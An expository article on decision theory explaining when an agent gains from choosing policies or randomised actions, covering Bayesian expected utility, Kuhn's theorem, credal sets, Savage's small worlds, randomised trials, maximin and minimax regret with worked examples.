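# Choosing policies rather than single actions when the state of the world cannot be known

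## States, actions, policies and randomised choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on what it does and partly on facts outside its control. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. In textbook problems it usually picks one action from a short list, but often it can also choose by tossing a coin, or adopt a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each observation it might make. The best-known modern arguments for randomising came from game theory, experimental design and machine learning, and *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) traces them to the 1920s and 1930s. Statisticians and philosophers have disputed them ever since, mostly because it is hard to see how tossing a coin could give the agent any useful information it lacks.

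### The parts of a decision

A state is everything relevant to the outcome that the agent does not choose. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave decision theory its standard form, illustrated this with an omelette, an example that *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory* (Machina, 2003) also uses. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The two possible states are that the sixth egg is good or that it is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and each action has a definite outcome in each state. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl ruins the other five. Using the saucer protects them but leaves a saucer to wash.

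Machina requires states to be mutually exclusive, to cover every case, and to have likelihoods that the agent's action does not affect. Covering every case is harder than it sounds, since a hollow egg would fit neither of Savage's columns. For a homeowner considering a lightning rod, "house burns" and "house survives" fail the last condition because the rod changes the chances of both. Machina instead uses a big strike, a small strike and no strike as the states, and counts the fire among the outcomes.

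The matching problem has two states, A and B, and two actions, also called A and B. The agent earns 10 if its action matches the state and nothing if it does not.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Action B** | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the agent. An agent with an even chance of 10 or 0 therefore has an expected utility of 5. Most of the disagreement over what to do depends on how the state came about, which the table leaves out.

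### Two ways to enlarge the choice

An agent can choose a policy instead of a single action, and it can choose randomly instead of deterministically. People often treat these as one change, though an agent can make either without the other.

A randomised action is a probability distribution over actions, which the agent carries out with a device independent of the state. Icard lets the agent use a coin with any bias, with no penalty for doing so. In the matching problem, the probability *q* of taking action A then fully describes the choice. The expected payoff is 10*q* in state A and 10(1 − *q*) in state B. These add up to 10 for every *q*, so changing the coin's bias moves expected payoff from one state to the other without changing the total.

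The randomising device must be independent of the state. Zollman (2020) points out in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that an agent with a magic coin that always matched the state would get the right answer every time.

Now the agent has a lamp instead of a coin, and sees it light up red or green before acting. In state A the lamp is red with probability 0.8, and in state B it is green with probability 0.8. A deterministic policy assigns action A or B to each colour, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such policies. The same counting rule applies in general. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Game Theoretic Analysis*, define a player's deterministic strategies as every combination of one action per choice point, including choice points that the player will never reach.

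| Policy | On red | On green | Expected payoff in state A | Expected payoff in state B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | 10 | 0 |
| Always B | B | B | 0 | 10 |
| Follow the lamp | A | B | 8 | 8 |
| Defy the lamp | B | A | 2 | 2 |

The agent does not randomise under any policy in this table, yet following the lamp earns 8 in both states, a total of 16, which is more than any coin toss can earn. The lamp does better because its colour gives information about the state, which a coin toss by construction does not. If the lamp's reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the advantage disappears, because the colour is then independent of the state and following it is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. In this example, the gain from a policy comes from using an observation. Whether tossing a coin can ever bring a gain is a separate and much more contested question.

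### Where to put the coin

An agent with a policy can randomise in two places. It can make one random draw at the start to select a deterministic policy, and then follow that policy to the end. This is a mixed strategy. Or it can wait, and randomise afresh at each decision point, with probabilities that may differ from one point to the next. This is a behavioural strategy. (Usage varies. Zollman and many other philosophers call any coin-flip between actions a mixed strategy; here the term always means a single draw over policies.)

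In the lamp example, a mixed strategy assigns a weight to each of the four policies in the table. A behavioural strategy needs only two numbers, the chance of taking A on red and the chance of taking A on green. These are enough to determine the expected payoff in each state, because the agent sees only one colour and what it would have done on the other does not affect the result. For example, one agent might draw "always A" or "always B" with equal chances, while another draws "follow" or "defy" with equal chances. Their mixed strategies differ, but both agents take A half the time on each colour and have an expected payoff of 5 in either state.

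Kuhn's theorem, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, generalises this to any agent with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets what it has observed or done. For every mixed strategy such an agent could use, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability and so achieves the same results. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, also state the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has such an equivalent. They credit both directions to Kuhn's 1953 paper and remark that most textbooks prove only the first. Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, had already proved the converse and credited the first direction to Kuhn.

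An agent that remembers its earlier moves can randomise at each step instead of drawing a whole plan at the start, and still behave the same way. Suppose the agent plays the matching problem twice, with no lamp, and its mixed strategy puts weight 0.3 on "A, then A", 0.2 on "A, then B" and 0.5 on "B, then B". To get the same behaviour without drawing a plan, it takes A in the first round with probability 0.5, the total weight on plans that open with A. If it took A, it takes A again with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, because "A, then A" has 0.3 of that 0.5. The chance of A twice is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as in the mixed strategy. If it took B, it plays B again, because the only plan that opens with B continues with B. At each step, the agent works out which plans could have led it there and randomises in proportion to their weights. An agent that has forgotten its first move cannot do this,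 and for such agents the equivalence can fail.

The theorem is useful because a behavioural strategy can take far fewer numbers to write down than a mixed strategy. An agent with ten separate decision points and two actions at each has 1,024 deterministic policies, so a mixed strategy takes 1,023 independent numbers, while a behavioural strategy takes ten. Thompson gave this kind of saving as the more important reason for studying behavioural strategies, because it was often much easier to solve a game in them first and convert the answer afterwards. The theorem shows that an agent that remembers everything can achieve the same results whether it randomises once at the start or separately at each decision point. It does not show whether randomising is worth doing at all.

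### When the state cannot be known

Not knowing the state is often harmless. If the agent in the matching problem knows that a fair coin sets the state, it can give each state probability one half. This assignment is a prior, a single probability distribution over states held before observing anything. The state can also be unknowable in three more troublesome ways.

An agent may have no grounds to assign a single probability to the state of the world. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a quick itinerary with a tight connection and a slow one with time to spare. The first leg runs late on 20% of days, but bad weather is forecast, and delays in such weather have run as high as 70%. The airline is supposed to be more reliable than most, but she doesn't know how to quantify that. She could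 set the probability of a delay at 0.45, but she would have no better grounds for that than for 0.35 or 0.6.

Such an agent can hold a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a prior. "Convex" means that the set contains every blend of any two of its distributions, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The traveller's credal set contains every distribution that puts the chance of delay between 0.2 and 0.7, end points included. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced credal sets in 1980, according to the page *imprecise probability* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinion.

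The committee is more than a list of separate ranges, because each member holds a whole probability distribution. The encyclopedia's example is an urn of 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing blue may be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so may the chance of yellow, but no member can set both at 2/3, because the two chances must add up to 2/3. Not everyone accepts that a rational agent needs such a committee. Defenders of a single prior hold that only limits of computation and introspection keep people from having exact probabilities. Their opponents reply that even an agent without those limits should lack exact probabilities when its evidence is poor.

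An agent may instead be unable to tell, or to remember, which situation it is in. For example, someone may know exactly what their tablets do, and have a fair idea of their own habits, but be unable to recall at noon whether they took the morning one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, call it absentmindedness when an agent cannot recall whether it has already been in the situation it now faces. They add that forgetting can be deliberate. One of their examples is a driving assistant that steps in when the human driver makes a serious mistake, and must judge the driver's skill without being allowed to store anything about them. Thompson suggested treating a team whose members cannot talk during play as one player. Such a player has the same problem, because it does not know at one move what it knew at another.

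Finally, the state may depend on how the agent chooses. A footballer taking a penalty faces a goalkeeper who has studied his earlier kicks. For the kicker, the direction of the keeper's dive is the state, and the more reliably he shoots left, the more often the keeper will dive that way. This breaks Machina's condition that the choice must not change the likelihoods of the states. Such dependence can arise from prediction or from similarity, as when two people reason so much alike that one's decision is evidence about the other's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, treat both within one framework.

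The matching problem can take any of these forms with the same payoffs. The agent may have been told nothing about how the state is set. It may be in its third round and unable to distinguish it from the first. Or somebody may have predicted its action and set the state to the other letter. An agent can also face more than one of these difficulties at once. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that an artificial agent that is part of the world it reasons about is too small to hold an accurate model of that world, and that the world may contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it.

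### Before and after

Ex ante means judged before the agent learns an observation or the result of its own coin, and ex post means judged afterwards. In the lamp example, an agent that judges ex ante compares whole policies, weighing what each would do on red against what it would do on green. Once the lamp is red, an agent that judges ex post considers only the entry for red and what it can infer from red about the state.

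A Bayesian agent revises its prior by conditioning, which means keeping only the possibilities that fit the observation and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. If its prior for state A was 0.5, observing red raises it to 0.8. An agent with a credal set usually conditions each member separately. If its probabilities for state A ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, they range from 0.5 to about 0.9 after it observes red.

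The agent's own coin toss gives it a different kind of information. When the coin lands on A, the agent learns what it is about to do but nothing about the state. Its view of its prospects may still change. Zollman notes that an agent which strictly preferred tossing the coin to taking A is now left with the option it liked less. Cooper and colleagues extend "ex ante" further, to a possibly hypothetical time before the agent faced the problem. They ask what the agent would have wanted to commit itself to then.

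The Bayesian, worst-case, limited-memory, updateless and infra-Bayesian views differ on what an agent may assume about the state, and therefore on whether it should choose an action, a randomised action or a whole policy. They also differ on whether the agent should still judge that choice ex ante after it has seen the lamp or the coin.

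## The Bayesian view: choose the action with the highest expected utility

A Bayesian agent ranks its options by their expected utility under its prior. It never does better by choosing at random, and under four conditions it gains nothing by fixing a policy in advance. This is the strongest case for choosing single actions, and each of the other four views conflicts with some part of it.

### Why no mixture beats its best component

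Suppose the agent in the matching problem gives state A a probability of 0.6. Action A is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and action B is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the agent takes A with probability *q*, its expected utility is

6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*,

which rises in a straight line from 4 to 6 as *q* goes from 0 to 1. A fair coin earns 5. Only an agent that is certain to take A earns the full 6.

The same holds for any number of states and actions. Write *p*(*s*) for the prior probability of state *s*, *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of action *a* in that state, and *δ*(*a*) for the chance that the randomised action *δ* gives to *a*. Then

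EU(*δ*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ *δ*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *s*) = Σₐ *δ*(*a*) [Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)] = Σₐ *δ*(*a*) EU(*a*).

The middle step only changes the order of the sums, which is valid because the coin is independent of the state and the prior stays the same whichever coin the agent picks. The result is an average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. As Savage (1972) put it in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a weighted mean cannot be greater than all its terms.

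Icard uses this to test any argument in favour of randomising. A way of valuing options is convex if a mixture never scores higher than the weighted average of its components' scores. Expected utility is convex because the two are always equal. Anyone who argues that randomising is strictly better must therefore value options in a way that is not convex, and explain why the agent should value them that way.

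The one exception is a tie, when the agent may randomize but has no need to. With a prior of 0.5, both actions have an expected utility of 5, and so does every mixture of them. Zollman points out that tossing a coin does not even break the tie, because the agent must now choose among infinitely many equally good coins, each with a different bias.

Zollman also connects the argument to the value of information. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its action is choosing to be less sure of what it will do than it could be. But in the classical theory, under suitable conditions, an agent never gives anything up to avoid free information. It tosses coins only between options it likes equally, so it has no reason to regret the toss afterwards.

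### When choosing a policy and choosing step by step agree

The agent now sees the lamp that is right 80% of the time. With a prior of 0.6 for state A, the expected utility is 6 for "always A", 4 for "always B", 8 for following the lamp and 2 for doing the opposite of what it indicates. An agent that compares these policies before the lamp lights up will choose to follow it.

Another agent waits to see the colour instead of planning ahead. It then conditions its prior on the colour and takes the action with the higher expected utility.

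| Lamp | Chance of this colour | Probability of state A given the colour | Action A is worth | Action B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.56 | 0.857 | 8.57 | 1.43 |
| **Green** | 0.44 | 0.273 | 2.73 | 7.27 |

It takes A on red and B on green, so it follows the lamp without having considered that policy. Its expected utility is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8, the same as the planner's.

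The two agents agree because the value of a policy splits into separate parts, one for each observation. If *π*(*o*) is the action that policy *π* assigns to observation *o*, then

EU(*π*) = Σₒ *p*(*o*) [Σₛ *p*(*s* | *o*) *u*(*π*(*o*), *s*)].

Each part, red or green, depends only on the action the policy assigns to that colour, so maximizing each part separately maximizes the total. Observations with probability zero add nothing to the total, so the policy can assign any action to them.

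Savage worked through a larger case in which a shopper decides whether to buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, worth 1 unit of utility. The shopper can also taste a few grapes first, and the taste has five possible results. With four possible purchases after each result, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. The shopper can find the best one by choosing the best purchase for each result separately, which means calculating only 20 expected utilities. The best policy is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the taste improves, and it is worth about 1.26. Tasting is therefore worth up to 0.26 to the shopper. Savage noted that its value could not have been negative, because the shopper is always free to ignore the taste.

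This agreement depends on four conditions.

The agent needs a single prior. If it has a set of priors (a credal set) and judges each option by the prior that gives the lowest expected utility, that prior may differ between observations, and then the values calculated for each observation no longer add up to the value of the policy.

The agent must update by conditioning, so that the probabilities it uses after seeing red match those in the red part of the sum.

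The Bayesian view requires the agent to have perfect recall. An agent that cannot tell its first round from its third has to use the same policy entry for both, so it cannot improve its action in one round without also changing its action in the other.

The states must also not depend on the policy. If somebody predicts the whole policy and sets the state accordingly, what the agent would do on green can affect its prospects on red.

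The linearity argument also depends on the last condition. In Icard's example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent learns the player's probabilities before moving. Any predictable player loses, and the best choice is to play all three moves with equal chances. The states here are the opponent's moves, and their probabilities depend on which coin the player uses, so the prior no longer stays fixed while the player compares coins.

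Each of the later views drops at least one of these conditions. The worst-case view does not assume a single prior, and the limited-memory view does not assume perfect recall. In the updateless view, the agent does not act on conditioned probabilities, and the main examples are problems in which the state depends on the policy. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the prior with a set of models, changes the updating rule, and allows the environment to depend on the policy.

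### Savage's grand and small worlds

Savage's formal theory treats a chain of decisions as a single decision, so a policy is itself a kind of action. A cook who breaks a rotten egg into the bowl must then find something else for breakfast, so Savage replaced "break into bowl" with several longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the egg is rotten. He summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with crossing bridges when you come to them.

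Following the first proverb to its limit would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in full detail, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it, not because people might come to regret the plan. He thought that even planning a picnic or a game of chess in this way was beyond human power.

An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations, and chooses between two actions after each, has 2,046 possible histories at which to act. It therefore has 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. An agent that chooses step by step doesn't have to list them all, but it still has to look ahead, because the value of an early action can depend on what it learns and does later. Icard gives the example of a diner who must decide whether to order a favourite dish or try a new one. A Bayesian diner would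 consider every possible sequence of meals and follow the plan with the highest expected total utility. Solving such problems exactly is computationally intractable.

Savage fell back on what he called small worlds. In practice, people isolate a problem simple enough that they can consider the possible consequences before acting. He admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing such problems well, and thought it might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

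His example is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a bad buy if illness in the family is about to leave him short of money. So outcomes that seem certain in a small world are gambles in the grand world, the one that leaves nothing out.

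This simplification can distort the agent's probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely, and the convertible is worth 3 units more to him than the sedan in a hot summer but only 1 unit more in a cool one. He would much rather win the convertible if the summer is hot than if it is cool. Anyone who treats the cars as fixed prizes and applies Savage's formula for small-world probabilities will infer from his choices that he gives a hot summer a probability of 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. His choices within the small world are consistent, but the inferred probability is wrong. Savage reserved the word "microcosm" for a small world whose probabilities and utilities match those of the grand one.

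Scholars disagree about how far this limits the Bayesian view. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere although Savage confined it to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the two proverbs to define the distinction. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. That is a fair reading of what Savage thought people could do, but he did not propose a different rule for large worlds, and he went on treating "Look before you leap" as the proper subject of his theory. His passage supports doubts about whether an agent can meet the conditions of the Bayesian argument, but gives no reason to think that an agent that did meet them should toss a coin.

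### When the state is another player's move

In game theory, the unknown state is often what another player will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some games have one only if the players can randomise. In a penalty kick where the keeper stops any shot he dives towards and misses all others, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose left or right with equal probability.

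Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain state. Each player puts everything he knows about his opponent into a prior and maximises expected utility. Kadane and Larkey found that distinctions central to game theory, such as whether a game has two players or many, then seem unimportant. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly matters more, which makes sense if the prior comes from watching the opponent.

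In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy of playing all three moves equally often does as well as the best single move only if the player thinks her opponent's three moves are exactly equally likely. Even a slight difference in those probabilities makes some single move better. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If she thinks her opponent will play rock with probability 0.36 and the other two moves with probability 0.32 each, paper has an expected utility of 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04, while the equilibrium strategy has an expected utility of 0.

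The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information: the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality. A further reply and a rejoinder followed. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) took up some of the arguments and described the exchange as a dispute over whether game theory or decision theory is more useful in competitive situations.

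Harsanyi was right that a good prior should use this information, but the information may not narrow the prior much. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* credits Kadane and Larkey with observing that rational players need not end up in a Nash equilibrium or any other particular solution. Suppose the kicker expects the keeper to dive left and shoots right, while the keeper expects a shot to the left and dives that way. Each player has chosen the best action given his beliefs, and neither has randomised, but the keeper is mistaken about the kicker. To rule this out, each player would need to know both that the other is rational and what he believes.

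Even if Harsanyi's information did lead the kicker to the equilibrium belief, he would have no positive reason to toss a coin. He would think the keeper equally likely to dive either way, so left, right and every mixture would be equally good. The two sides disagree about which prior a player should have, but the linearity argument holds for any prior. The coin could be strictly better if the keeper can learn or predict the kicker's policy, because the state then depends on that policy.

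### Randomised experiments

Medical researchers commonly regard randomised controlled trials as the strongest form of evidence. These trials assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in other ways that affect recovery. Randomisation is puzzling to a Bayesian, because each assignment of patients to treatments is an action like any other, and some should be more informative than others.

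In Icard's example, an experimenter has four participants and is certain that only one of their attributes, which two of them have, could affect the outcome. There are six ways to assign two people to each group. Four of these put one person with the attribute in each group, as the experimenter wants. The other two put both people with the attribute in the same group, which makes its effect indistinguishable from the treatment's. Choosing at random from all six therefore carries a one-in-three chance of a useless experiment. Choosing at random from the four good assignments does no harm, but it is no better than deliberately picking one of them.

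Savage (1962), in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, made the same point with a farm trial. Experimenters often use a Latin square, a grid in which each treatment appears once in every row and column. A random draw might produce a square in which the treatments run in regular diagonal lines across the field. If the soil also gets richer in that direction, the treatment's effect is hard to separate from the soil's, and Savage thought it would usually be very unwise to use such a design just because it had been drawn at random. An ideal Bayesian would choose the layout they expected to be most informative and would not need to randomise.

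Savage still considered randomisation an important invention, but admitted that its value baffled Bayesians more than it did other statisticians. He explained that real people have vague probabilities and are tempted to deceive themselves, and that an investigation usually concerns more than one person. His emphasis had changed since his 1954 book, which described randomisation as one of the most important ways to bring groups of people to virtual unanimity. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, he said he would now express himself very differently.

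Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld later distinguished two purposes that Savage's explanation had not separated. In an experiment to learn, one person wants to find out whether a treatment works, while in an experiment to prove, the experimenter wants to convince somebody else, such as a government agency. The agency may suspect that the experimenter chose a favourable assignment, or may have a rule against accepting any trial without randomisation. Its verdict then depends on how the experimenter made the assignment as well as on which patients received which treatment. This violates the condition that states do not depend on the policy, so a Bayesian experimenter can have a good reason to randomise.

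Randomisation is harder to defend when the purpose of an experiment is to learn. *In Defense of Randomization* mentions two common arguments for it, that it helps people with different opinions agree and that it reduces the effect of unknown biases. Only the second could apply to someone working alone. Its best-known source is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that the uncontrolled causes that may influence a result are innumerable. Bayesians reply that an experimenter can include unknown causes in the prior. This answers the argument in principle, but the experimenter must then assign probabilities to causes that nobody has thought of.

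Some trials fall outside this division. Senn argues in *Fisher's game with the devil* that even a Bayesian should accept that randomisation is necessary in some types of trial where blinding is important. Blinding means that people in the trial must not know who receives which treatment, and it gives the experimenter a reason to be unpredictable even when there is no agency to convince. If doctors can work out a fixed rule for assigning patients, they may let it influence whom they enrol or how they judge recovery, and the results then depend on the rule.

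### When there is no time to form a prior

Icard accepts the linearity argument but considers agents that cannot meet its requirements. Working out a sensible prior and calculating the expected utility of every option both take effort. An agent that has to act before it has finished must choose whatever looks best at that point, which is sometimes a randomised action.

With enough time and enough film of the keeper, the penalty kicker might find a direction that gives him better than an even chance. In the few seconds he has, he may not know of one, but flipping a fair coin guarantees him an even chance whatever the keeper does. Icard calls this rationale for randomizing "banal but unassailable". It is also compatible with the Bayesian view, since Bayesians have long accepted that people must sometimes decide before they can form proper probabilities.

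This defence of randomising is quite limited because it applies only while the agent has no opportunity to think further, and the agent may expect that more thought would lead it to a single action. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the stronger claim that more thought always yields a better method without randomness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later disagreed about this claim. Icard's second rationale, which concerns limited memory, applies even to agents with unlimited time to think.

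The kicker must also have some way of judging that the coin looks best. He prefers it because it gives him a one-half chance of scoring whichever way the keeper dives, while any fixed direction could leave him with no chance. He cannot be comparing expected utilities, because he has no prior with which to calculate them.

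## The worst-case view: mix actions when no probability can be given

The penalty kicker who tosses a coin is comparing the worst case of each option. Every option, including a coin toss, has a lowest expected payoff across the possible states, and an agent can follow the maximin rule by choosing the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. This rule requires no prior, and under it a coin toss between actions can be strictly better than any single action.

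### Von Neumann's theorem and Wald's game against nature

In the matching problem, actions A and B each guarantee only 0, but they fail in different states, so mixing them can guarantee a higher expected payoff. If the agent takes A with probability *q*, it expects 10*q* in one state and 10(1 − *q*) in the other. The lower of these is highest at *q* = 0.5, where the agent expects 5 in either state.

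Could some cleverer option guarantee more than 5? Suppose an opponent sets the state and wants the agent to do badly. If the opponent picks state A with probability *p*, an agent that knows *p* can expect 10*p* or 10(1 − *p*), whichever is larger. The opponent can hold this down to 5 by setting *p* to one half, but no lower. So 5 is both the most the agent can secure and the least to which the opponent can limit it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always coincide when the numbers of actions and states are finite:

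max over *δ* of min over *s* of Σₐ *δ*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *s*) = min over *p* of max over *a* of Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

This is the minimax theorem, and it depends on randomising. In the matching problem, an agent limited to single actions can guarantee only 0, while an opponent that must announce a single state cannot keep the agent below 10.

The *p* that solves the right-hand side is called the least favourable prior. A Bayesian who holds it values A, B and the coin at 5 each, and so has no objection to tossing. The worst-case agent also values the coin at 5 but values A and B at 0.

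The statistician Abraham Wald applied this reasoning to problems with no opponent, treating the unknown state as if an adversary had set it. In a passage of his 1950 book that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote, he called the minimax solution generally reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. (Wald minimised the largest loss, which amounts to maximising the smallest payoff.)

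Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that Wald compared whole policies, which assign an action to every possible sample of data, and judged each by its expected result in each state before the data arrive. In the lamp example, following the lamp guarantees 8. No policy guarantees more, because 8 is the most that any policy is worth under a prior of one half. Manski adds that data can be useful even when they carry no information, because the agent can use them to randomise. If the lamp is right only half the time, a Bayesian has no reason to look at it, but a worst-case agent without a coin would follow it to guarantee 5.

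The cook can follow Wald's rule without believing that nature is an opponent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents maximin as one way to look for an action that works uniformly well over all the states on the agent's list. He also notes that the list leaves out possibilities nobody has conceived of, so the guarantee does not cover them.

A more serious problem is that maximin ignores evidence that leaves both states possible. An agent offered either action A or a sure payoff of 0.01 will take the 0.01, and mixing the two only lowers the guaranteed payoff. It will make the same choice even with good but inconclusive evidence for state A.

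### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A bettor wins $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is the chosen colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single prior fits these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

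Howard Raiffa replied the same year. Draw a ball from the unknown urn without looking at it, then toss a fair coin, and call red on heads and black on tails. If a fraction *r* of the balls are red, the chance of a correct call is

½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½,

whatever *r* may be. The coin has turned a bet with an unknown chance into a bet with a known one.

Raiffa was defending Savage's axioms. Someone who would pay extra to bet on the known urn can get the same chance of winning from the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose which color to bet on, so the extra payment looks foolish. But the argument also gives people with Ellsberg's preferences a reason to value the coin. They prefer a bet on the known urn to a bet on red from the unknown urn, so if the coin makes the two urns equivalent, they should also prefer tossing the coin to betting on red.

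Both conclusions require the person to treat a bet on the unknown urn, with the color chosen by a coin toss, as equivalent to a bet on the known urn. This is easiest to accept in Raiffa's order of events, where the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. A person who tosses first and sees heads now has an ordinary bet on red, and decision theorists disagree about whether the mixture keeps its value at that point.

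### Maximin expected utility

Between a single prior and no probabilities at all lies the credal set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maximin expected utility, evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(*δ*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ *δ*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

The agent chooses the option with the highest V. This rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when the credal set *C* contains only one distribution, and to Wald's rule when *C* contains every distribution.

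Suppose that in the matching problem the probability of state A lies between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Option | Worth if P(A) = 0.4 | Worth if P(A) = 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| **Action B** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Even mixture** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mixture scores higher than either action alone, which the Bayesian argument showed to be impossible for expected utility. It is possible here because the rule evaluates A with one distribution and B with another. Action A is worth only 4 if state A has probability 0.4, and B is worth only 3 if that probability is 0.7, but no distribution in the set makes both actions that bad at once. In Icard's terms, this way of valuing options is not convex, so it meets his requirement for any argument that a coin can be strictly better. Zollman observes that the mixture improves the worst case but worsens the best. The even mixture gives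 up the chance of an option worth 7, but the rule ignores that loss because it counts only the worst case.

The best coin is fair even though the range leans towards state A. The lowest value is 6 − 2*q* for *q* above one half and 3 + 4*q* for *q* below one half, so it falls as the coin becomes more biased in either direction. Only a fair coin has a value that does not depend on the unknown probability.

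In the matching problem, an agent with a credal set gains from mixing only when the better action differs across members of the set. If the range were 0.55 to 0.7, action A would be worth at least 5.5 and would be the better action under every member, so using any coin would lower the guarantee.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. Savage's tradition uses an independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes the agent's preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same prospects in every state. They object that the full axiom ignores hedging. An agent that likes A and B equally may still prefer a mixture of the two to B alone, because mixing A with B evens out the payoffs across states, while mixing B with itself does not.

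A further axiom, called uncertainty aversion, says that an agent that is indifferent between two options must consider any mixture of them at least as good as either. These axioms and standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity all hold exactly when the agent's choices fit the worst-case formula for some utility function and some credal set. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, its choices determine the credal set uniquely.

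This does not prove that a rational agent should value the coin. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, mixing never hurts by assumption, so a Bayesian who rejects the conclusion can reject the axiom. The framework also mixes options state by state, as if the coin always landed after the state was fixed. Manski similarly says that theorems of this kind interpret choices and do not prescribe them.

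### Minimax regret and divided treatment

Minimax regret, like maximin, needs no prior. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its payoff and that of the best action for that state. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the matching problem this again gives an even mixture, with a regret of 5 in each state, but in some other problems the two rules lead to different choices.

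Suppose a health planner has two treatments for a large group of patients who all look alike. Treatment *a* cures half of those who receive it. Treatment *b* is new and cures either 20% or all of them, and the planner has no basis for assigning a probability to either case. The planner can give *b* to any fraction of the patients.

| Share given *b* | Cured if *b* is bad | Cured if *b* is good | Maximum regret |
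|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **62.5%** | 0.3125 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |
| **Everyone** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

Maximin gives everyone *a*, because each patient moved to *b* lowers the number cured in the bad case. Minimax regret gives *b* to 62.5%. Manski derives the general formula. If M_a is the most that *a* can beat *b* by, and M_b the most that *b* can beat *a* by, then the share given *b* is

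M_b / (M_a + M_b),

and the maximum regret is M_a M_b / (M_a + M_b). Here M_a is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and M_b is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the share is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the maximum regret is 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875. At this share, the planner loses as much by having given *b* to too many people, if *b* is bad, as by having given it to too few, if *b* is good. A Bayesian planner would give everyone *b* if she thought the chance of the good result was above 0.375, and everyone *a* if she thought it was lower.

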